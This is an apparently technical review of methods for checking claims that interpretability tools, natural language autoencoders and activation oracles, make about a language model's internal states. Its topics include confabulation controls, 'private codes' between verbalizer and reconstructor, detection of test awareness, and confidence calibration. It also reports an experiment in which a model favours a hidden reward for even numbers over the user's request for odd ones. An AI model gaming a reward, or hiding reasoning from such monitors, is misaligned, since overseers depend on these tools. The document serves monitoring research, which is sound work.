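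The claim that the model thinks a letter from a bank is a scam can pass five checks even when it is false. The auditor draws 20 explanations, and all 20 mention phishing. The explanations at the nine preceding tokens mention it too, because those activations also encode "letter from a bank". An oracle trained on the same examples outputs "yes" for "Does the model think this letter is a scam?" and for two rewordings. A second NLA, trained from a new seed on the same summaries, produces the same claim. An SAE feature labeled "banking correspondence" is also active, which seems to fit.

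Checks provide less evidence when they share sources of error. Suppose a claim starts with a 50% chance of being true, and each check supports it 90% of the time if it is true and 30% of the time if it is false. If the five checks err independently, each success multiplies the odds by 3, so five successes multiply them by 3⁵, or 243, and raise the probability to 99.6%. If a shared cause makes the checks always succeed or fail together, five successes provide no more evidence than one, and the probability rises only to 75%.

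Real checks will usually fall between these extremes, and current tools have a lot in common. The oracles in the secret-word test and both halves of an NLA all start from copies of the target model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the instructions for Claude's summaries introduce unknown biases into their NLAs. They also trained their oracles on LatentQA, a set of questions about activations that was also used to train earlier oracles. *Building Better Activation Oracles* argues that these questions often ask for details that the activation may not contain, which could teach an oracle to guess. Two oracles trained on LatentQA might therefore agree because they learned to make the same guesses.

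Shared weights also help, because a copy of the target is well suited to reading the target's activations. SAEs avoid some of the overlap because they are not language models and don't learn from written summaries. But a language model often writes their labels, and that model may make the same associations as the verbalizer.

The best way to find out how much the checks overlap is to run them all on cases where the claim is known to be false. In the mail example, the auditor could collect a few hundred genuine bank letters that the model handled as ordinary mail and count how many produce a phishing claim that passes all five checks. This gives a false-alarm rate for the checks combined, whether or not they are independent. If the claim passes on most of those letters, its recurrence on the original letter is no reason to believe it.

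## Testing whether a claim depends on the activation

A claim can recur in every sample and at every token because the tool guesses it from the topic. For example, a verbalizer might add "Joseon dynasty" to its description of every activation about Korean court records. To find out whether a claim came from the activation, an auditor has to remove or change the activation and see whether the claim changes.

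### Removing or replacing the activation

The simplest control removes only the activation. With an activation oracle, the auditor asks the same question but adds nothing at the placeholder tokens. If the oracle still answers "yes" to "Is the user a Russian speaker?", the question alone was enough to produce the answer. Zhao and colleagues made a similar comparison by asking a model their questions about patients without giving it any information.

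Leaving the activation slot empty can give a misleading result because the tool wasn't trained on empty slots. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave activations to a copy of the target model that hadn't yet been trained to read them, it wrote nonsense. A trained verbalizer might do the same when the activation is missing, and the claim would then disappear whether or not it came from the activation. The average activation over many texts is a better substitute because it is more like a normal input but carries no information about the text in question.

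The text-only control gives a language model the input text without the activation and asks for the same description. It tests whether a claim goes beyond what a reader could work out from the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept that a model with the full text would probably do well on all the tests they used to track how informative their NLAs were. So those tests can't show that an NLA reveals anything the text doesn't.

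Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) raise the same issue in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, where "privileged" means available only from inside the model. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, cites Li and colleagues for the finding that many of the tasks used to test verbalizers can be solved without the target model's internals. Lek and colleagues cite Li and colleagues for the point that a verbalizer's output can reflect the verbalizer's own knowledge.

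The text-only control would help with the case where Claude Opus 4.6 answered an English prompt in Russian. An auditor could give another model the prompt up to the word before "vodka" and ask it to guess the user's native language. If that model rarely guessed Russian, the NLA's repeated references to a Russian speaker would be hard to explain as guesses from the text. If it often guessed Russian, the activation could still represent a Russian speaker, but the NLA's explanation would be weaker evidence that it does.

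Claims about test awareness are harder to separate from the text, because many test prompts look like tests to any reader. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues prefer an NLA to asking the target model a follow-up question, such as whether the transcript comes from an evaluation. A follow-up question lets the model draw new conclusions from the whole transcript, while the verbalizer has only a single activation to reason from. But that activation may still carry enough of the topic for the verbalizer to conclude that the prompt is a test, even if the target model never did.

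Another control gives the tool an activation from a different text, and the choice of text determines what the result shows. Suppose an NLA claims that a text mentions King Jungjong. If the claim disappears when the auditor substitutes an activation from a cake recipe, the claim depends at least on the activation's broad topic. If the claim persists with an activation from a text about a different Joseon king, the name is probably a guess based on the topic.

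The substitute activation also has to come from a different document. Dingeto tested probes against the activation in the next row of the dataset and found accuracy above chance, at 0.163. Neighbouring rows often came from the same document, so they encoded the same facts. Accuracy fell to chance when the activations came from rows half the dataset away.

Lek and colleagues' pairs of similar texts allow a strict version of this control. A reader model chose between two answers to a question about one text, given that text's own explanation, the paired text's explanation, or no explanation. With no explanation, it performed at chance. From the 800th training update onward, the text's own explanation raised the log-probability of the correct answer by 0.31 to 0.49 on average, depending on the target model, and the paired text's explanation lowered it by 0.91 to 1.86. The typical probability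 of the correct answer therefore rose from 50% to between 68% and 82% with the text's own explanation, and fell to between 8% and 20% with the paired text's explanation.

The explanations therefore depend on the activation closely enough to separate texts that share most of their words. The wrong explanation seems to mislead more than the right one helps, partly because the log-probability can rise by at most 0.69 from a starting point of 50% but can fall without limit. The test covers only the claims that bear on the question, so an explanation could pass and still contain several guesses.

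### Running the method on a random network

A stricter control is to run the whole method on a network with random weights. Such a network has learned nothing, so if the method finds the same things in it as in a trained network, those things didn't come from training.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) takes its title from a 2009 neuroscience study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Because standard analyses made many comparisons without correcting for chance, they found regions of the salmon's brain that seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs.

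Méloux and colleagues produced a similar result with a randomly initialized BERT. They ran it on 300 film reviews, and a simple probe on its activations predicted whether a review was positive more accurately than chance. This can happen because random weights scramble the input without erasing it. A review that contains "awful" still produces different activations from one that contains "superb", and a probe can learn the difference.

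Their remedy is a significance test. The researcher applies the method to the trained network and gets a score *T*, such as a probe's accuracy, then applies it to *B* randomized copies and counts how many score at least as high. The *p*-value is

*p* = (1 + number of randomized copies scoring at least *T*) / (*B* + 1)

They applied the test to probes for three kinds of information, with 20 randomized copies each time.

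- **Sentiment.** Probes on every layer of the trained BERT beat random guessing by a wide margin, but no layer differed significantly from the randomized copies.
- **Parts of speech.** Only the middle layers did significantly better than the randomized copies.
- **Geography.** Probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of Pythia-160M, a small language model. The randomized copies kept the trained word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token before the first layer, and these already contained some geographical information. The last layers of the trained model still did clearly better.

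Twenty copies are too few for a strong conclusion in either direction. Even if the trained network beats all of them, *p* is 1/21, or about 0.048, just below the usual threshold of 0.05. The result would no longer be significant after correcting for having tested many layers, which is the correction the salmon study was about. A few hundred copies would be better, and randomizing a small network takes little compute.

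Méloux and colleagues ran their own random-network tests only on probes. They cite other researchers who found similar failures in other methods. In random networks, for example, sparse autoencoders found apparently interpretable features, and some methods traced plausible mechanisms.

For an NLA, an auditor would have to train a new verbalizer and reconstructor on the random network's activations, since the existing pair has learned to read only the trained network's. The new NLA might well describe the input text correctly, because random weights preserve much of the text. The control wouldn't count against these descriptions, since they would be true. But if the new NLA also reported that the random network "suspects a test", the same report about the trained network would be much weaker evidence that it does.

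Méloux and colleagues regard this test as a very low bar. The underlying problem, they argue, is that many different explanations can fit the same data equally well. They propose treating an explanation as a statistical estimate, which requires a researcher to specify which questions about the network the explanation should answer, what form it may take and how to measure its errors. An explanation *e* then has an expected error

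*L*(*e*) = average over questions *q* of *D*(true answer to *q*, answer that *e* gives to *q*)

where *D* measures how far apart two answers are. If only one explanation has the lowest expected error, enough data can identify it. If several do, more data of the same kind won't decide between them, and the researcher should report the whole set, just as a clinical trial reports a confidence interval.

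This framework clarifies what the training of NLAs can establish, though it doesn't provide a working method for them. The question is what the activation was, the explanations are paragraphs, and the error is the distance between the original activation and the rebuilt one. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* reports that paragraphs with one false claim do almost as well as the original paragraphs. The set of nearly best paragraphs would therefore include both true and false versions of the same claim, and reconstruction would support only a claim on which they all agreed.

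### Deleting and flipping claims

Reconstruction offers a way to test claims without labels. If a claim describes something in the activation, removing it from the explanation should make the activation harder to rebuild. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested this by deleting claims one at a time from explanations by the Opus 4.6 NLA. On average, deleting a true claim damaged reconstruction more than deleting a false one, and deleting a false claim did more damage if the claim was related to the text. Both differences were noisy in individual transcripts, and the researchers call the reconstructor a weak verifier of single claims.

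Another weakness of deletion is that it removes more than the detail in question. Deleting the sentence "the text mentions a Korean historical figure named Jungjong" removes the words "Korean historical figure" as well as the name, so reconstruction could suffer even if the name contributed nothing. This may be why false claims on the right topic seemed to matter more than unrelated ones.

Dingeto's *flip test* replaces one detail of an explanation with a false alternative, such as changing "Jungjong" to the name of another king, and leaves the rest alone. It scores a reconstruction by how closely the direction of the rebuilt activation matches that of the original, where 0 is the average match with an unrelated activation and 1 is a perfect match. A claim is *grounded* if flipping it lowers the score by more than a threshold. A grounded claim can still be false, because the test only measures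 whether the reconstruction depends on it.

Dingeto applied the test to Anthropic's NLA for Qwen2.5-7B. The NLA's explanations of web text scored 0.84 on average, and a language model picked out 1,517 specific claims from them. At a threshold of 0.05, only 2.1% of the claims (about 32) were grounded, with a 95% interval of 1.5% to 2.9%. The share was 4.2% at a threshold of 0.02 and 1.6% at 0.10.

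The high score came from the general meaning of the explanations. It fell only to 0.75 when Dingeto paraphrased them and to 0.72 when he masked function words such as "the", but it fell to 0.04 when he masked content words. The explanations also did much more than repeat the input, since the reconstructor scored only 0.27 when given the raw text instead. Part of that gap arises because the reconstructor was trained on explanations rather than raw text.

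The 2.1% figure is a lower bound, because the reconstruction score often misses information that the activation does contain. In a control, Dingeto appended candidate topics to the explanations and ranked the topics by the resulting score. This recovered a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. If flips missed grounded details at the same rate, the true share would be about 7.5% (2.1% divided by 0.28). This estimate is rough, because a specific detail may be harder to detect than a topic. A flip could also miss a detail that the explanation repeats elsewhere, since the reconstructor can still use the other mention.

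Linear probes on the activations gave similar results. After correction for chance, they recovered specific facts about 6% of the time and the general meaning about 18%. These results support the conclusion that a linear probe can't read most of the specifics at that layer, which is weaker than Dingeto's conclusion that most are missing from the activation. Some specifics become readable later in the network. For 316 false claims, Dingeto checked whether the true detail that the explanation had missed was among the 50 tokens that the target model's output stage ranked highest. It was there 0.6% of the time at the layer the NLA reads and 10.1% at a later layer.

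The test depends heavily on the quality of the edits. The first language model that Dingeto used to write the flips changed only the intended claim in 68% of cases. In most of the rest, it also rewrote surrounding text, which made grounding look about seven times as common as it was. The reported results come from a second model, whose edits were valid 99% of the time. An auditor can avoid writing flips by masking the words of the claim with neutral filler and checking whether the score falls. The two methods almost always agreed on which claims were grounded.

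A fall in the score is therefore reasonable evidence that the reconstruction depends on a claim, but if the score doesn't fall, that is poor evidence that the activation lacks the information. The score is also unreliable for detecting well-chosen falsehoods. In an experiment on a version of Pythia-160M, replacing a true word in an explanation with a random false one lowered the score by 0.173, while replacing it with whichever false word scored best lowered it by only 0.022. Since training rewards high scores, the false claims that remain after training may well be ones that barely lower the score.

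### Private codes

A reconstruction can also depend on a false claim. The verbalizer and reconstructor are trained together, which can produce a convention in which "market" helps rebuild the activation for a story set in a forest. Dingeto calls this a *private code*. The term describes a pattern in the results and doesn't imply any intention to conceal.

To study private codes, Dingeto trained small language models on stories made by filling the blanks in a fixed template, so the correct details were always known. Each activation came from a point in the story after the name, place and object but before the activity and the ending. The table shows one explanation, which scored 0.94.

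| Detail | Story | Explanation | Fall in score when flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | Mia | Mia | 0.01 |
| Place | forest | market | 0.10 |
| Object | compass | mirror | 0.11 |
| Activity | juggle | paint | 0.14 |
| Ending | bead | shell | 0.00 |

The reconstruction depends on three false details and hardly at all on the one true detail. The word "paint" matters most, although the story had not yet mentioned any activity when the activation was taken. If we treated grounding as truth, the flip test would lead us to accept the three errors and reject the correct name.

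Private codes appeared in all five standard training runs, across these stories and a second set about a marketplace. For the affected details, the share of grounded claims was 30 to 80 percentage points higher than the share of true claims.

An independent reconstructor can expose these codes. Dingeto trained one without showing it the original verbalizer's output, then used it to repeat the flip test. For the details that carried codes, the share of grounded claims fell from 0.53–0.89 to 0.08–0.23. True claims remained grounded, though their grounding should have fallen too if the new reconstructor were just worse at reconstruction. A reconstructor trained on differently worded descriptions gave similar results.

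It is less clear how common private codes are in large NLAs. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for hidden messages by paraphrasing explanations, shuffling their points and translating them into French. They found little evidence of hidden messages, since reconstruction got only slightly worse. Dingeto's paraphrases of the Qwen explanations gave a similar result. These tests can rule out codes that rely on exact wording or order. They would probably miss a code like the one in the table, because the French word for "market" still means market, and the reconstructor could still use it to rebuild "forest".

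Swapping reconstructors would be a better test, and two suitable NLAs already exist. Lek and colleagues' NLA for Qwen2.5-7B reads the same layer as Anthropic's, but a different language model wrote the summaries it first trained on. A researcher could pass either verbalizer's explanations to the other NLA's reconstructor and see which claims stayed grounded. The reconstructors might still share some habits because both started as copies of Qwen, so a claim that passed might still contain codes.

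Dingeto also tried two fixes. Rewarding the verbalizer for grounded claims raised the reward but not the share of claims that were grounded, because the verbalizer learned to merge and rearrange its sentences. Changing the target model's training worked better. An extra term kept chosen facts easy for a linear probe to read, and the codes disappeared from the story experiments. On Pythia-160M, the share of stated words that were true rose from 6% to 44%, though grounded but false wording remained common. The method protects only facts chosen beforehand, and applying it to a finished model requires further training.

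### Information that reconstruction cannot reward

Reconstruction can also fail to reward a description that is true and informative. Lek and colleagues show this with an activation of two numbers that is equally likely to be (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) or (0, −1), which point right, left, up and down. If the activation is (1, 0), the explanation "horizontal" is true and rules out half of the possibilities.

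The reconstructor must still give a single answer of length 1. If it answers "right", its squared error is 0 when the activation points right and 4 when it points left, so the average is 2. If it answers "up", the error is 2 either way. Without the explanation, "right" gives errors of 0, 4, 2 and 2, which also average 2. In general, the lowest average error is

2 − 2‖μ‖

where μ is the average of the activations that fit the explanation. Right and left cancel out, so μ is zero with or without the word "horizontal", and the verbalizer earns nothing on average for writing it. It wouldn't lose anything by writing "vertical" either. If the reconstructor answered "up" to that word, its error would still be 2.

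Lek and colleagues' alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation along with the explanation. In their example, the noisy copy is about equally close to "right" and "up". By Bayes' rule, the probability of "right" is about 51% from the noisy copy alone and about 96% once the explanation rules out "up" and "down". The explanation now improves the reconstruction, so the verbalizer receives a reward for it.

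Real activations have thousands of numbers and are unlikely to cancel so neatly, so the example shows only that the problem can occur. In all three models tested, Flow-NLA produced fewer unsupported and contradicted claims than ordinary training. On Gemma-3-12B, for instance, they made up 60.8% of claims instead of 77.8%. Lek and colleagues caution that they can't attribute all of the improvement to the new reward, because the runs differed in other ways. The new reward still doesn't check claims against the text, so it can favor a false claim that helps predict the activation.

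### Confabulation during training

If true claims help reconstruction more than false ones, training for better reconstruction should reduce confabulation. Neither study that tracked confabulation found a reduction. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims about the text stayed roughly flat during training on three Claude models, which they take as a sign that the reinforcement learning probably doesn't directly encourage confabulation. Lek and colleagues repeated the training on three smaller open models and found that confabulation rose as reconstruction improved, with correlations of 0.78, 0.96 and 0.90.

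Those correlations overstate the disagreement, because the index behind them measures two things:

*I*(*t*) = ½ [*R*(*t*)/*R*(0) + *D*(*t*)/*D*(0)]

Here *R* is the share of claims that are unsupported or contradicted, *D* is the number of writing defects per explanation, such as repetition or unfinished sentences, and time 0 is the start of reinforcement learning. The share of unsupported or contradicted claims rose by at most 11 percentage points, to between 78% and 84%, an increase of no more than about a sixth. Writing defects rose by 0.71 to 1.00 per explanation, to between 1.4 and 1.6, an increase of at least three quarters. These estimates are approximate because they combine averages with single checkpoints, but most of the rise in the index must have come from writing defects. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also found that writing quality declined steadily.

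The remaining difference could have several causes. Lek and colleagues count a claim as bad if the text doesn't mention it, while Fraser-Taliente and colleagues count claims that are verifiably false. If training made explanations more specific, the first measure could rise while the second stayed flat. The target models, judges and starting summaries also differed. On this evidence, unsupported claims rose modestly for small open models and didn't clearly change for the Claude models. A better reconstruction score is therefore no reason to trust an NLA's individual claims more.

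### Steering with an edited explanation

Interventions on the target model can test a claim without relying on the reconstruction score. In one experiment, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the model's state and checked whether the NLA's claims changed accordingly. They took the difference between the model's activations on a prompt stating that it was being tested and on a matched control prompt. They scaled this difference to a tenth of a typical activation's length and added it to the model's activations at every layer. On all six evaluations they tried, adding the difference increased the number of transcripts that counted as test-aware, and subtracting it reduced that number.

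The increase isn't surprising, because the researchers had just added information about testing to the activation that the verbalizer was reading. The decrease is more useful, because it suggests that the NLA's original claims about testing depended on something the subtraction removed, whether or not that was a belief.

The researchers also worked in the other direction, by editing a claim and checking whether the model's behavior followed. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, which ended in "grab it". The model usually ended the next line with "rabbit", and at the line break the NLA's explanation already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" throughout the explanation. They passed the original and edited versions through the reconstructor, subtracted one result from the other to get a vector Δ, and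 added it to the model's activation *h* at the line break:

*h* → *h* + α‖*h*‖ Δ/‖Δ‖

The number α sets the strength of the change relative to the length of *h*. At strengths of 0.5 and above, the model stopped using "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The researchers put the success rate at roughly 50%. Some completions were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat", and fewer than 80% ended with "mouse" or "house".

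Replacing the whole activation with the one rebuilt from the edited text had no effect on Opus 4.6. The same replacement consistently produced "mouse" on Claude Haiku 3.5, with an NLA trained at the layer where earlier work had located the rhyme planning. The choice of layer may explain part of the failure on Opus 4.6.

The researchers point out an obvious weakness in the couplet experiment. The edited text contained the word "mouse", so the vector might simply have made that word more likely. The experiment with rewards for even numbers avoids this, because the edit changed "reward" to "penalty" without mentioning odd numbers. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number when its instructions included the reward information, and always gave an odd one, as the user had asked, when they didn't. The researchers averaged the vectors from five edited explanations, added the average at a single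 token of the instructions, and repeated the procedure ten times. This made odd answers more common than adding a random vector did, and every answer was still a number.

The random vector didn't have this effect, so not just any disturbance produces it. But the vector from the edit might have erased the reward information instead of reversing it, which would also have returned the model to the odd numbers the user wanted. To separate the two explanations, a researcher could ask for any whole number while the instructions still rewarded even ones. Erasing the reward should restore the model's usual mix of odd and even numbers, while turning it into a penalty should make even numbers rarer than usual. The original behavior also changed with the size of the reward, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it reliably through Anthropic's public interface.

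Even a completely successful edit would support only the claims it changed. The vector is the difference between two reconstructions, so whatever the two texts share largely cancels out. The invented quotation about a white jacket was in both versions of the rabbit explanation, so the model's switch to "mouse" is not evidence for or against it. The researchers also changed several words at once, so the result doesn't show which of them mattered.

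Successful steering also does not prove that the claim was true before it was edited. The reconstructor, which turns text into activations, may produce an effective "mouse" vector whether or not the model had been planning to write "rabbit". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues mention an earlier system, HyperSteer, which learned to produce steering vectors directly from written prompts, without a description of the model's state. A useful control would make the same edit to an explanation in which the rabbit claim is known to be false, such as one a researcher has written for a couplet about something else. If the resulting vector produced "mouse" just as often, the steering result would be evidence that the reconstructor can produce effective activations, but not that the verbalizer describes them accurately.

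## Attaching a confidence to a claim

These checks give an auditor an error rate for the concept, and perhaps a share of matching answers or a fall in a reconstruction score, but not the probability that the claim is true. To get that probability, the auditor needs a confidence score that has been compared with known answers, and a way to combine the score with the base rate and other evidence.

### Expected calibration error

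The comparison of sampling temperatures relied on expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between confidence and accuracy. If *N* answers are sorted into bins by confidence, and bin *b* holds *n*_b answers with an average confidence of conf(*b*) and a share acc(*b*) correct, then

ECE = Σ_b (*n*_b / *N*) × |acc(*b*) − conf(*b*)|

Suppose a tool makes 100 claims that fall into three bins.

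| Claims | Average confidence | Correct claims | Share correct | Gap | Gap × share of claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.30 | 10 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| 30 | 0.60 | 15 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| 20 | 0.90 | 14 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.04 |

The ECE is 0.05 + 0.03 + 0.04 = 0.12. With only 100 claims, some of this may be noise. A perfectly calibrated tool with the same three confidence levels would still score about 0.06 on average, because the share of correct claims in a small bin rarely equals its confidence.

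If every claim has its bin's average confidence, the AUROC is 0.72. There are two easy ways to reduce the ECE to zero. One is to replace the confidences of 30%, 60% and 90% with 20%, 50% and 70%, which leaves the AUROC at 0.72. The other is to give all 100 claims a confidence of 39%, the overall share that are correct, which lowers the AUROC to 0.5. Only the first method lets a reader pick out the more reliable claims, including a group of 20 of which 70% are true.

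### Rescaling a confidence

Changing 30%, 60% and 90% to 20%, 50% and 70% is an example of rescaling. One standard method, Platt scaling, fits two numbers *a* and *b* to answers whose truth is known and replaces each confidence *c* with

*ĉ* = σ(*a* · logit(*c*) + *b*), where logit(*c*) = log(*c* / (1 − *c*))

A simpler method, temperature scaling, divides logit(*c*) by a single fitted number, which is separate from the sampling temperature. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (Shen, 2026) proves that a strictly increasing rescaling leaves AUROC unchanged, because it never changes which of two answers has the higher confidence.

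In an extreme case, Torrielli and colleagues asked the Qwen3-8B oracle, after it had named a secret word, how confident it was on a scale of 0 to 100. It nearly always wrote a high number, but only 41% of its answers were right, so the ECE was 0.58. Platt scaling, fitted on half of the samples, reduced the ECE on the other half to 0.009, which is about as low as chance differences between halves of this size allow. In effect, the rescaling replaced nearly every number with 41%. The AUROC was 0.516, so the rescaled confidence barely distinguishes right answers from wrong ones. The fit also used samples from all 20 secret words, and rescaling generally works less well on words left out of the fit.

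Temperature scaling reduced the same error only to 0.241. Shen explains that it works poorly in such cases because dividing a logit by a positive number can't change its sign, so a confidence above 50% stays above 50%. If every confidence starts above 50% and only 41% of answers are right, the ECE can't fall below about 0.09.

Confidence scores from ordinary language models can also have low calibration error while ranking correct answers above incorrect ones no better than chance. *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models* (2026) reports that one baseline method applied to Llama-3.1-8B had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.013 and an AUROC of 0.495 on trivia questions.

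The Brier score combines both properties in one number. It is the average of (*c* − *y*)², where *y* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better. On Qwen3-8B, the probability that the oracle assigned to its answer scored 0.246, slightly worse than the 0.243 it would have scored by stating 41.4% every time. The probability scored this poorly despite an AUROC of 0.84 because it was far too low on average. Rescaling can correct that, but it cannot raise the written number's AUROC to 0.84. AUROC is therefore the better guide for choosing a source of confidence when labeled data are available.

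### Five sources of confidence

Torrielli and colleagues compared five sources on the secret-word task. Each cell shows AUROC first and ECE second, before any rescaling.

| Source of confidence | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3.6-27B | Gemma-2-9B | Gemma-3-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer | 0.840 / 0.255 | 0.835 / 0.131 | 0.666 / 0.037 | 0.905 / 0.151 |
| Agreement among 20 answers (temperature 1.0) | 0.829 / 0.057 | 0.851 / 0.147 | 0.724 / 0.177 | 0.887 / 0.134 |
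| Written number | 0.516 / 0.582 | 0.404 / 0.753 | 0.500 / 0.783 | 0.531 / 0.562 |
| Probability of the label "very high" | 0.812 / 0.425 | 0.778 / 0.069 | 0.635 / 0.181 | 0.813 / 0.088 |
| Forced choice among 20 words | 0.940 / 0.078 | 0.936 / 0.080 | 0.922 / 0.090 | 0.959 / 0.131 |

The probability of the answer takes the least compute of any useful confidence measure. The oracle writes one answer, always choosing the most likely next token, and the researcher multiplies the probabilities of the tokens that make up the answer word. The result tends to be too low because it covers only one way of writing the answer. If an oracle gives "moon" a probability of 50% and "Moon" 20%, its total probability for the word is at least 70%. Measuring agreement among sampled answers avoids this problem by counting both spellings as the same answer, but it takes twenty runs instead of one.

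The written confidence was the worst source on every oracle. On Gemma-2-9B, the oracle wrote "100" for essentially every answer. On Qwen3.6-27B, the written confidence was higher on average for wrong answers than for right ones. In the two samples from a model hiding "blue", agreement was 75% for the correct answer and 10% for the wrong one, but the written confidence was 100% for both.

Torrielli and colleagues attribute this to chat models' tendency to state high confidence whatever the question. Shen's tests of eleven ordinary models fit that account. The median written confidence stayed between 80% and 100% for every model on both question sets. Larger models were better calibrated only because their accuracy rose towards their written confidence, which was high regardless. Gemma3-12B answered 89.2% of school science questions correctly, but its written confidence had an AUROC of just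 0.509.

Written confidence is sometimes informative, however. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, asked an ordinary Gemma 3 27B to choose a confidence class for its answers, mainly to trivia questions, and obtained an AUROC of 0.71 and an ECE of 0.12. Their experiments suggest that the model forms this confidence just after the answer, before it has to state it, and that the confidence contains information beyond the probabilities of the answer's tokens. The oracle for the same model reached an AUROC of only 0.531. The gap could come from the oracle's training, the injected activations, or the two studies' different questions and response formats. An auditor should test that oracle's written confidence before using it.

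Scoring fixed labels recovers much of the information that the written number loses. The researchers asked the oracle to reply with "very low", "low", "medium", "high" or "very high", then computed the probability of each label instead of reading the reply. "Very high" was almost always the most likely label, but its probability varied and was usually higher when the answer was right.

The probability of a "very high" reply was also well calibrated on the two 27B oracles. That may be partly luck, since it is not the probability that an answer is correct. On Qwen3-8B, its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.425. On Qwen3.6-27B, assigning the labels values from 0.1 to 0.9 and taking the weighted average instead raised the ECE from 0.069 to 0.329. Label scores are therefore better used for ranking answers unless labeled data are available to rescale them.

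The confidence could also come from a probe on the oracle's own activations. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026), a probe on a forecasting model had an expected calibration error of 0.044, compared with 0.093 for the model's written confidence. When the model wrote 93%, it was right only 70% of the time. Training a similar probe on an oracle would require labeled answers, and Torrielli and colleagues did not try it.

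### Why listing the candidates helps

In forced choice, the auditor supplies a list of possible answers, and the oracle doesn't write freely. The method computes the probability *P*(*w*) that the oracle would give each listed word *w* as its answer, then divides by the total for the list:

confidence in *w* = *P*(*w*) / Σ_v *P*(*v*), where *v* runs over the listed words

Suppose an oracle's most likely answers are "secret" at 40%, "password" at 20% and "yes" at 10%. Among 20 listed words, it gives "moon" 6%, "snow" 1% and the other 18 a total of 2%. In free text, the top answer is "secret". In forced choice, only the 9% on the listed words counts, so "moon" gets 6/9, or 67%.

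Removing the generic answers raised accuracy on every oracle, for example from 22% to 59% on Gemma-2-9B and from 23% to 53% on Qwen3.6-27B. The confidence scores separated right answers from wrong ones better than any other source. On all four oracles, at least 90% of the answers in the top half by confidence were right.

Torrielli and colleagues attribute the gain to *surface form competition*, a term from *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021). In that paper's example, a person wants to submerge himself in water, and the options are a coffee cup, a whirlpool bath, a cup and a puddle. A language model may give most of its probability to "bathtub", a good answer that isn't listed. That leaves little for "whirlpool bath", and the model may choose "puddle" because it is a more common phrase. The term fits the oracles only loosely, because "secret" isn't another way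 of writing "moon". The simpler explanation is that nearly all of the oracles' wrong answers named no listed word, and the list rules those out.

Forced choice can still favor words that get a high probability whatever the activation is. Holtzman and colleagues correct for this by dividing each candidate's probability by its probability without the specific question. With an oracle, an auditor could instead divide by the word's probability when the oracle receives an average activation. Suppose "book" gets 6% with the real activation and 5% with the average one, while "rock" gets 3% and 0.5%. Ordinary forced choice would pick "book", but the corrected version would pick "rock" because its ratio is 6 and the ratio for "book" is 1.2.

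Torrielli and colleagues' version doesn't include this correction, which would need testing. For the largest GPT-3 model, the correction raised accuracy from 61% to 67% on a set of common-sense questions, but lowered it from 58% to 54% on a test of choosing how a passage continues. *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) also warns that moving probability onto the listed answers does not guarantee better choices.

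The method doesn't transfer well to natural language autoencoders (NLAs), for which the natural equivalent is to score rival descriptions by how well each one rebuilds the activation. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* found that the true description always scored better than descriptions of other activations, but it scored better than fluent descriptions containing one or more false claims only 56% to 64% of the time. Replacing the true description with a fluent false one increased the angle between the rebuilt and original activations by 0.06 degrees, compared with 23.86 degrees for a description of a different activation. If a fluent false description and the true one are equally likely to be true before scoring, the one that scores better has only a 56% to 64% chance of being the true one.

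### When the answer may not be on the list

Forced choice always selects a listed word, even if none of them is correct. Dividing each word's probability by the list's total can also hide how improbable all the listed words are. If "moon" had a probability of 0.006%, "snow" 0.001% and the rest 0.002% combined, the confidence in "moon" would still be 67%. An auditor should therefore also report the list's total probability and compare it with the total for models known to have no secret word.

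Language models handle "none of the above" badly, which weakens the obvious remedy of adding it to the list. *None of the Above, Less of the Right* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested 28 models on multiple-choice questions in which "none of the above" replaced the correct option. Performance fell by 30% to 50%. DeepSeek-V3 went from 90.8% to 65.7%. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) had found the same problem in earlier models, which chose the option too rarely even after seeing examples. These were ordinary models answering exam questions, and nobody has shown that oracles do better.

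Kadavath and colleagues had more success asking whether a single proposed answer was true or false. Their largest model was well calibrated on these questions, except for some overconfidence near 0% and 100%. An auditor could ask an oracle about each candidate separately, which would allow the oracle to reject all of them. Oracles based on Qwen models often default to "No", so the auditor would need to compare the scores for "Yes" and "No" with the same scores for models without a secret.

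A two-option question can be even more misleading because its result looks like a complete answer. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* uses one, with the options "evaluation" and "deployment". If "evaluation" scores *d* higher than "deployment", its probability between the two is σ(*d*), so a difference of 0.5 gives 62%. It would be wrong to report this as a 62% probability that the model believes it is being tested, because the model may represent neither idea and the figure has not been checked against cases where the answer is known.

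### Which method to use

Torrielli and colleagues recommend a method for each situation.

| | No labeled data | Labeled data |
|---|---|---|
| Auditor can list the possible answers | Forced choice | Forced choice |
| Oracle must answer in free text | Agreement at temperature 1.0 | Agreement at a tuned temperature, or the rescaled probability of the answer |

Labels can still improve forced choice. Platt scaling reduced its ECE on Gemma-3-27B from 0.133 to 0.012 when the fit covered all the words. For free text, the rescaled probability of the answer takes much less compute than agreement, but it ranked answers noticeably worse on Gemma-2-9B. An auditor with enough labels can compare the two methods' AUROC before choosing.

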